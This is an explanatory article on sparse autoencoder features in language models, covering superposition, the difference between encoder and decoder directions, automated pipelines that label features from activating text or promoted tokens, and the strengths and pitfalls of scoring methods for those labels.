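# Explaining sparse autoencoder features: verbalising their representations and inferring their meaning from behaviour

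## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what an explanation of one claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a language model. This activity is a long list of numbers, which the SAE rewrites as a sum of a few pieces from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and it fires when its piece is part of the sum. Many features fire on something a person can recognise. For example, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

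Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that have numbers but no names. An explanation, or label, is a short description of a feature that a person or another language model writes afterwards. A label can be right about one part of a feature and wrong about another, so whether it is right depends on what it claims.

### Directions and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position through a stack of layers. The vector starts as an embedding, which is fixed for each token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, and attention layers also bring in information from earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework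 for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions (numbers in the list) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction.

A list of *d* numbers can be treated as a vector in *d*-dimensional space, and most work on SAEs assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction in that space. The further the activity extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The assumption does not always hold, because some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line,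 according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

Most concepts do not have a neuron (one of the individual units inside a layer) to themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a small network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, spread out as a pentagon.

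Packing features together this way causes interference. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, and the network can filter out the faint false readings. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. There is certainly competition for space in real networks, though. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by the 2021 paper's count, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

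### The autoencoder and its two vectors

If the activity at a token position really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then it should be possible to recover the stock. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer transformer, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did similar early work. An SAE takes the activity h, a vector of *d* numbers, and computes

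z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, produces z, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary and so is usually many times longer than h. The function f sets most of those numbers to zero. The simplest choice of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder, on the second line, uses the nonzero numbers to build ĥ, an approximation of the original activity h. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, or biases.

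Training typically minimises a quantity of the form

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

which charges the SAE for getting the activity wrong and, at a rate λ, for the total amount of firing. Some SAEs drop the second charge and simply keep the *k* largest entries of z, a rule known as TopK. Either way the result is sparse. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied, fewer than 60 features were active at once, and one of the dictionaries had about 131,000 entries. Neither charge has anything to do with meaning. That features often make sense to people is a finding about the models, and training does nothing to enforce it.

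Suppose a feature in a two-dimensional example has the row (0.8, −0.6) in W_enc and a bias of −0.5, and the activity is (2, 1). The encoder multiplies matching entries and adds them up, 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, then adds the bias to get 0.5. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the feature fires at 0.5. If its column of W_dec is (1, 0), it contributes 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0) to the reconstruction. If the activity had been (1, 2), the total including the bias would have been −0.9, which ReLU sets to 0, so the feature would have contributed nothing.

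The feature thus has two vectors. The encoder direction, (0.8, −0.6), determines when it fires, and the decoder direction, (1, 0), is what it adds back when it does. The equations don't require them to match, and superposition is a reason for them to differ. Suppose the dictionary also holds a feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). One unit of activity along that direction scores 0.6 against (1, 0), which would be a false reading, but zero against (0.8, −0.6). The encoder direction is tilted away from the decoder direction, which keeps the other feature from affecting the reading. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the same explanation for real SAEs: the two vectors would coincide if all features were at right angles, and the more a feature resembles others in the dictionary, the more its two vectors differ.

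Researchers measure the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the toy example it is 0.8. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found roughly the same average in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, although the figure fell to about 0.55 in early layers. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

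A moderate tilt might be harmless, but sometimes the two vectors differ in meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four known directions and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that direction 1 appeared only with direction 0. The feature for direction 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, and the feature for direction 1 now added back both directions. Training favours this arrangement because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature fires instead of two, and the reconstruction is just as good.

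The same thing happens in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fires on that token instead, and its decoder direction includes a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth the size of the one in the main "starts with S" feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed this component, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

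*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature in a TopK SAE can have exactly the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because other features keep outranking it. Finding a concept's direction in the decoder therefore doesn't show that the feature fires when the concept is present.

### Three claims in one label

Someone who labels a feature "war" may be making any of three claims. The trigger claim is that text about war makes the feature fire. The effect claim is that the feature, when it fires, pushes the model towards talking about war. The concept claim is that the feature's direction is how the model represents the idea of war. The trigger claim concerns the encoder direction, and researchers can test it by running text through the model. The effect claim concerns the decoder direction and how later layers use it, and researchers can test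 it by changing the feature's value and observing the result.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war when active. Together, these suggest a feature for war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". So "business competition" is fair only as a trigger claim and "war" only as an effect claim, and a good concept claim has to draw on both.

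Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions for each of 100 SAE features, one written from the text that activates the feature and one from the tokens that its vector promotes. The descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the token-based description covered a broader concept than the text-based one. For another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The comparison used only descriptions that had passed automatic tests on both the input and the output side, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

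In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model produce, using Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they multiplied the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to list the 20 tokens the feature most favours. They then checked whether the feature fires on those tokens and whether amplifying it makes the model produce them. One feature in layer 8 favours variants of "primary", and 82% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are on its list. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 favours variants of "hair", yet none of its top activating tokens are on its list. Amplifying it by the right amount led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Across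 6,800 sampled features, features rarely scored high on both checks. Early layers mostly held features tied to the input, and late layers held features that drive the output.

Features of the "hair" kind can be hard to describe from the text they fire on. Paulo and colleagues report one that makes the model output words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts have no other simple description.

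Other features have effects that no list of words would convey. Liu and Deng found features whose decoder directions change which earlier positions the next attention layer attends to. Removing one of these features typically disturbed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much, depending on the model and layer, as removing another feature of similar size that fired at the same place. An accurate effect claim for such a feature would describe what it does in the model's computation and might not name a topic at all.

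The concept claim is the most ambitious of the three, and no experiment tests it on its own. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use "concept" to mean a human-understandable description of a regularity the model learned in training. A concept label is an interpretation that should account for both what triggers the feature and what effects it has. It also assumes that the feature's direction represents something people have words for. Elhage and colleagues chose not to include that assumption in their definition of a feature in the superposition paper, because a model that predicts protein folding might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

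### Who needs labels, and two ways to get them

People amplify a feature to steer what a model writes, use features to edit or remove knowledge, and trace how features combine to produce an answer. For each of these, they need labels to find the right feature among a great many. Monitoring a model for bias or deception also requires the feature to fire every time the behaviour occurs, and the "starts with S" feature's failure to fire shows that a plausible label does not guarantee this. There are millions of features across models and layers, so labelling them by hand is not feasible.

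Much of this work uses Neuronpedia (*Introduction*), an open-source platform that combines a public database of data from inside models with free tools for exploring them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it with support from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and others. It began by crowdsourcing explanations of neurons and then turned to hosting SAEs, as *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* explains. By 2026 it held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and let users search 50 million features and other vectors. A feature's page shows the text on which the feature fires most strongly, the tokens it promotes and a box for trying out new text. Researchers who need existing labels to train or grade a new method usually take them from Neuronpedia, and these labels then serve as reference explanations.

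Researchers produce new labels in two main ways. In the first, they run the subject model (the model whose features they want to explain) over a large corpus, collect passages on which a feature fires, called activating examples, and have a language model summarise what the passages share. The result is a behaviour-inferred explanation, a term that also covers descriptions based on a feature's effects on the model's output.

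The other way to explain a feature starts from its decoder direction and needs no examples of the feature firing. Researchers add the direction to a language model's internal activity, or replace some of that activity with it, and prompt the model to describe the direction in words. A model used this way is called a verbaliser. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several on labels from Neuronpedia in *SAEVerbalizer*.

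## Inferring an explanation from the text that activates a feature

Summarising activating examples is the older of the two methods, and researchers first used it on neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 received lists of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and wrote a short account of what the neuron fires on. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 accounted for most of their neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations.

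Later that year, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. For each feature, they gave the explainer (the model that writes the description) 49 examples, including both strong and weak activations. Paulo and colleagues then used an open-source pipeline to explain millions of features. The research group EleutherAI had described an early version of this pipeline in July 2024.

### From a corpus to a label

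Paulo and colleagues first ran their subject models over 10 million tokens of a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. The choice of text matters because the explainer has nothing to summarise for a feature that never fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, 15% never fired on this corpus, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

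For each feature, Paulo and colleagues then picked 40 passages in which it fires, each 32 tokens long. Passages this short suit most features, but the researchers expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. They put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires and, after each passage, listed how strongly it fires on each of them.

Finally, they gave the marked passages to Llama-3.1-70B and asked it to describe what the marked text has in common. They instructed it to be concise, settle on a single description, and ignore uninformative passages. The prompt also contains worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

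Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a real feature. It fires in passages containing these fragments:

- "will return to about its"
- "will contractively return"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

The explainer wrote the label "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding that these often indicate a return or reversal. A person reading the same five fragments would probably mention the idea of going back first. The label mentions it second, after a category broad enough to include "moved ahead". The label also leaves out nouns, although "return" in the third fragment is one. To find out how much such faults matter, the researchers gave the label to a judge model and asked it to pick out other passages that activate the feature.

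A better explainer raises the detection score (the judge's accuracy, where guessing gives about 0.5) only up to a point. The median score was 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B's labels, 0.74 for the 70B model's and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Labels that a human wrote for 100 features also scored 0.74. Showing the 70B model 40 examples instead of 10 raised its score from 0.71 to 0.74, but showing it 60 did no better than 40. Asking it to reason step by step before answering didn't improve the score.

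### Strong examples or the whole range

A feature may fire at 50 on one passage and at 2 on another. The simplest approach is to show the explainer only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. The alternative is to sample from the whole range, either at random or by sorting the passages by strength, dividing the list into ten equal parts and drawing some from each.

An explainer that sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can miss part of what the feature responds to. Given only those passages for one feature, the explainer used by Paulo and colleagues described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. So the feature responds partly to the letters "buff", which was not apparent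 from the strongest passages. The wider label had a detection score of 0.93, against 0.74 for the narrower one.

A second feature showed the opposite result. The passages that activate it most strongly are about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

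Across more than 500 features, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The median detection score was 0.72 for labels based on the strongest passages and 0.74 for labels based on the whole range. That small advantage depends on the test, which drew its passages evenly from all ten strength levels. EleutherAI had seen the same pattern in GPT-2 and said that labels should score higher when the examples and the test passages come from the same distribution.

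Which approach is better depends on whether weak activations are informative. If they are mostly noise, leaving them out of the explainer's examples loses nothing. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's apparent meaning, especially in small dictionaries. However, the weaker activations of the "buffer" feature did carry information.

### SAGE: testing explanations on new text

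The passages so far all activate the feature, so the explainer has to guess which text does not. The LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* says this lack of negative cases is part of the reason some labels are too broad or too specific. Bills and colleagues had already found in 2023 that they could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, running those through the subject model and having GPT-4 revise its explanation.

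Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system around this idea, using GPT-5 for every role. GPT-5 first reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. The prompt requires each explanation to be specific enough to test, and at least one must concern text that should not activate the feature.

For each explanation, GPT-5 then writes a test sentence. The system runs the sentence through the subject model and the SAE, and GPT-5 reads off the feature's activation and chooses between four responses:

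- accept the explanation, if the feature fired as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests have failed;
- refine it, if the result matched only in part;
- keep it and try a different sentence, if the result contradicted it and the reason is unclear.

The loop runs until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or until the loop reaches its turn limit. A review step can add a few more tests. GPT-5 then combines the accepted explanations into a final description, which can have several parts if the feature responds to several unrelated things.

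For one feature in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the baseline label was English negative contractions with "n't". The feature didn't fire on "won't" or "don't" in SAGE's test sentences. The final description was much narrower, covering only the ending "'t" after "can". In Gemma-2-2B, a feature with a label about multithreading and locks fired on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, but its activation stayed at its baseline level on "He turned the lock on the door."

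Han and colleagues compared SAGE with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass from the same passages, following Neuronpedia's procedure. They tested four layers in each of three models. For the first measure, generative accuracy, a language model wrote sentences from the explanation alone. A sentence counted as a success if it made the feature fire at more than half its highest strength in the original ten passages. SAGE scored higher in all twelve layers, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.30 for the single-pass labels. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, SAGE scored 0.67 and the single-pass labels scored 0.12.

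The gain was much smaller on the second measure, the correlation between the real activations and those a model predicts from the explanation. The average correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.71, and one layer showed no change.

The gap between the two measures is unsurprising, because SAGE's loop writes sentences and checks whether the feature fires, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy tests. That measure also favours narrow explanations, since a description that covers only one of the things a feature responds to can get a perfect score. The test doesn't check for activating text that the description leaves out. The sample was also small, with ten features per layer, or 120 in all. The results are good evidence that testing finds boundaries a single pass misses, as with "can't", but weaker evidence that the final descriptions are complete.

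### Describing what a feature promotes

SAGE refines only the claim about what activates a feature, not the claim about how the feature affects the model's output. For some features, the effect is more informative. EleutherAI found a feature that fires on a mixture of function words and punctuation, in which Llama-3-70B could find no pattern. The feature promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". When given a list of these tokens, Llama revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

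Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two methods, which they call output-centric, for describing features from such lists. The first, VocabProj, needs no text. Like Arad and colleagues' method, it multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, but it first applies LayerNorm, the rescaling the model uses after its last layer. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

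VocabProj ignores the layers between the feature's direction and the output. The second method, TokenChange, includes them. The researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, then run it again with the feature fixed at a high value. They average the change in each token's score over all positions and give the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest averages and the 20 with the lowest.

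A blog post on the same work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a Gemma-2-2B feature that fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year". The explainer related the feature to political events when given the activating text, and to measuring time when given the promoted tokens. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model continue "election" with "year" or "inauguration" with "day".

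Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the subject model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The explainer never saw the amplified text.

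The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream.

| What the explainer worked from | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| VocabProj tokens | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange tokens | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| All three in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 |

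Descriptions based on activating examples do better on the input test, those based on a feature's effect on the output do better on the output test, and combining the two kinds of evidence does better on both. The pattern is less clear for residual-stream features in Llama-3.1-8B, where descriptions based on activating examples passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for VocabProj and 72.0% for TokenChange, which both use output evidence. VocabProj is also weaker in early layers, where there is more computation between the feature and the output.

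The promoted tokens helped with the input test, which is a little surprising because EleutherAI had tried adding them to the prompt and found no significant improvement in how well a judge could recognise activating text. Differences between the two tests may explain this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description has an advantage on their input test because sentences written from it are more likely to contain at least one word that activates the feature. That advantage does not apply when a judge sorts existing passages.

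The promoted tokens can also help with features that have no activating examples. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning they never fire on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and tried to make them fire, using both random combinations of the listed tokens and sentences that a language model wrote from the output-centric descriptions. They succeeded with 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those from the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons). Of the features they revived, 73% fired on a single listed token placed after the start-of-text marker, while 12% fired on the written sentences. The token lists were therefore a much better guide to what fires these features than the descriptions written from them.

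### What the explainer sees

In all of these methods, the model that writes the description reads text and never receives the feature's vector. In the basic pipeline, the text is a set of marked passages, and SAGE adds sentences with their measured activations. VocabProj comes closest to using the vector, since it computes its token list directly from the decoder direction. But the explainer still gets only 100 tokens and misses anything in the direction that they don't convey. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that tracks position in the text, which a list of words can't naturally express.

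## How an explanation is scored

Most scores test an explanation against the subject model. Researchers use the explanation to predict something they can measure, such as which passages make the feature fire or what the model writes when they amplify the feature, and check the prediction. Simulation, detection, fuzzing, generative accuracy and the input and output scores all work this way. For reference agreement, a judge model compares the explanation with an existing label without involving the subject model, so the score is only as reliable as that label.

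The choice of score can determine which of two labels looks better. For example, a feature might fire on bowed string instruments (violins, violas, cellos and fiddles). One explainer might label it "orchestral instruments", which is too broad, and another might label it "violins", which is too narrow.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored their neuron explanations by simulation. A language model reads the explanation and a set of passages, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a, over all tokens in all passages:

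r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the true activations score 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, because it depends on the pattern of activations and not on their size.

The passages are usually a mixture of those that activate the neuron or feature most strongly and random ones. A simulator can therefore earn credit for telling the two kinds of passage apart, even if it has no idea which tokens matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into two parts to separate these skills:

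r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In the first part, r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average. In the second, r_b is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave every token its passage's true average would score exactly η.

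For 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A rule that simply predicted activity on the first five passages in each file, where OpenAI lists the strongest ones, scored 0.227. GPT-4 was not given the passages in that order, so it cannot have used this rule. But a correlation of 0.160 does not by itself show that a simulator can pick out the right tokens.

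### Detection

Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests, because an SAE feature is silent almost everywhere and whether it fires matters more than how strongly. In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five shuffled passages at a time, and says for each passage whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In their main comparison, each feature had 100 activating passages and 100 passages on which it doesn't fire. With equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy is the same as its balanced accuracy:

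balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

Suppose the string-instrument feature fires on five of ten passages. Two of the five mention violins, one a viola, one a cello and one a fiddle at a barn dance. Given the label "orchestral instruments", the judge accepts all of these except the fiddle. It also accepts one of the other five passages, about a trumpet. The balanced accuracy is ½ × (4/5 + 4/5), or 80%. Given "violins", the judge accepts two of the activating passages and none of the others, so the balanced accuracy is ½ × (2/5 + 5/5), or 70%.

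The broad label scores higher here partly because only one of the non-activating passages is about an instrument. If all five were about trumpets, flutes and drums, the judge would accept all of them with the broad label, and its score would fall to ½ × (4/5 + 0), or 40%. The narrow label would still score 70%.

Random non-activating passages favour broad labels. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage rarely contains even the right word, such as "trumpet". The test therefore can't distinguish a feature that fires on that word everywhere from one that fires on it only in certain contexts. They suggest using features with similar decoder directions to find harder passages, which would also test whether a label distinguishes related features.

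Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, raise two further objections to yes-or-no tests, one of which concerns rare features. If a feature fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000, a random sample of text will probably contain neither. A judge that always answers no will then be right every time, whatever the label is. Including a fixed number of activating passages, as Paulo and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

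The other objection, which applies however researchers choose the passages, is that a label can correctly describe where a feature fires but not where it fires most strongly. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three passages, one from each of the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and ask it to rank them by how strongly the feature fires, using only the explanation. The score is the share of triples the judge puts in exactly the right order, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

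They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the triggers for strong and medium activations. Ranking favoured the correct explanation for all 80 features. Asking the judge to predict activation strength in fixed bins favoured it for 67, and yes-or-no scoring favoured it for at most 22. The yes-or-no result was almost inevitable, because both explanations predict that the feature fires on the same text.

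### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests an explanation against individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A passage counts as correctly marked only if every marked token fits.

A label can pass fuzzing and fail detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information in a formal or descriptive tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could match a marked "is" to that description. It scored only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because it is so vague about context.

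Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of each link the feature fires on.

Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that need less compute did much worse. One, with a correlation of 0.34, measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the activating text. The other, with 0.32, uses a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage.

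The way a pipeline builds its fuzzing passages can reveal the correct answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each activating passage is a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked, whereas in non-activating passages it almost never is. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges averaged 0.838.

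Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The judges do not seem to have relied on the middle token. For the first 50 features, each of three judges saw 16 passages where that rule gives the wrong answer, and got 14 or 15 right. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features score highest and found no clear sign of this, although the test used only one scorer and 49 features. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and checking that the score drops sharply when researchers shuffle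 the explanations between features.

### Generative accuracy and the input score

Generative accuracy, which Han and colleagues used to test SAGE, has a language model write new sentences from the explanation, whereas detection and fuzzing start from existing text. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes ten sentences, and the threshold for success is half the feature's maximum activation recorded on Neuronpedia.

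Generative accuracy reverses the ranking of the two string-instrument labels. Ten sentences written for "orchestral instruments" might include four about violins, violas or cellos and six about flutes, trumpets and drums. If the four activate the feature strongly, the label scores 40%. Ten sentences written for "violins" would all mention violins and could score 100%. Generative accuracy doesn't penalise the narrow label for leaving out violas, cellos and fiddles, because none of its sentences are about them. In detection, the same omission makes the label miss three of the five activating passages.

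The same effect occurs with real labels. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues found that the label "HTML tags and their attributes" scored 0, while a label naming the opening and closing tags for superscript scored 1. The first label covers superscript tags, but a writer given only that label has little reason to choose them.

The threshold also depends on which text Neuronpedia searched. Another Gemma-2-9B feature, related to the programming language Dart, had a recorded maximum of 80.6, so a sentence needed just over 40 to succeed. One of the sentences written from an explanation reached 135.5. If that had been the recorded maximum, the threshold would have been about 68.

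The input score is the percentage of explanations that pass the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which has no such threshold. The test takes the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and an explanation passes if the average for the five activating sentences is even slightly above the average for the five others. Suppose only one of the five "orchestral instruments" sentences mentions a violin, and the feature fires at 10 on that sentence and at 0 on the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so the label passes. On generative accuracy, the same five sentences would score at most 20%.

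A completely irrelevant label usually fails because the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, and a tie doesn't count as a pass. The input score is therefore good at catching wrong labels, but it often can't distinguish a rough label from an exact one. He et al. also report the gap between the two averages, which keeps more information. However, the gap is in raw activation units, which vary widely between models. The average gap was below 10 in the Llama-3.1-8B layers they tested and above 100 in the Gemma-2-27B layers, so it is useful only for comparing labels for the same features.

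### Scoring the effect on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output score, unlike the scores above, tests an explanation against what the feature does to the subject model's output. The model writes three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with a different random feature amplified in each. The judge has to use the explanation to pick out the feature's set. Each set contains 12 short texts, from three prompts at four strengths of amplification.

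A rough label may be enough to pass the test. If amplifying the string-instrument feature makes the model write about violins, a judge could match those texts to "orchestral instruments" or even "music", because the other two features are random and unlikely to promote anything similar. The test would be harder if they promoted flutes and pianos.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score needs no rival features. A language model reads text that the subject model wrote with the feature amplified, and the researchers measure how probable the explanation then seems to it. They subtract the same measure for text written without the amplification:

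S = average log p(explanation | amplified text) − average log p(explanation | normal text)

Intervention scores can be compared fairly only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. In Gemma-2-9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, as one would expect if some features are easier to describe by their effects.

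### Agreement with an existing label

Meng and colleagues score SAEVerbalizer, their system for explaining features from decoder directions, by reference agreement. A judge model, Qwen3-30B, compares the new explanation with Neuronpedia's reference explanation and answers yes or no. The score is the percentage of features that get a yes.

The judge's instructions are lenient. It should answer yes if the two explanations are synonyms, overlap strongly, or have a strong logical or contextual association, or if one is a subset or superset of the other. It should answer no only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". If the reference were "bowed string instruments", both "orchestral instruments" and "violins" would match, and "music" probably would too. High reference agreement is therefore evidence that the explanations have the right general subject, but not that they have the right breadth.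 Meng and colleagues say that high agreement does not establish correctness, because the references are only inferences from activating examples.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded judge instead. GPT-4.1 mini rates how well each label matches a reference from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the rating to a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. In the prompt's examples, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" rates 4 against a reference about music, and "mentions of dogs and cats" rates 2 against one about farm animals. The judge can give partial credit to a label that is too broad or too narrow, but it is also lenient. A label about Shakespeare's plays rates 5 against a reference about works by Shakespeare, and the prompt tells the judge to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5.

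Li and colleagues report that this judge agrees with a human 81.25% of the time, but that figure includes partial credit. One annotator looked at 100 pairs of explanations, each with its reference, and either picked the better explanation or called a tie. The judge's ratings led to the same verdict in 64 cases and the opposite preference in only three. Near misses earned partial credit, such as 0.75 when the annotator called a tie and the judge's two scores differed by 0.25. The test supports using the judge to compare explanations, but it did not check whether a given rating, such as 4, means the same to a person.

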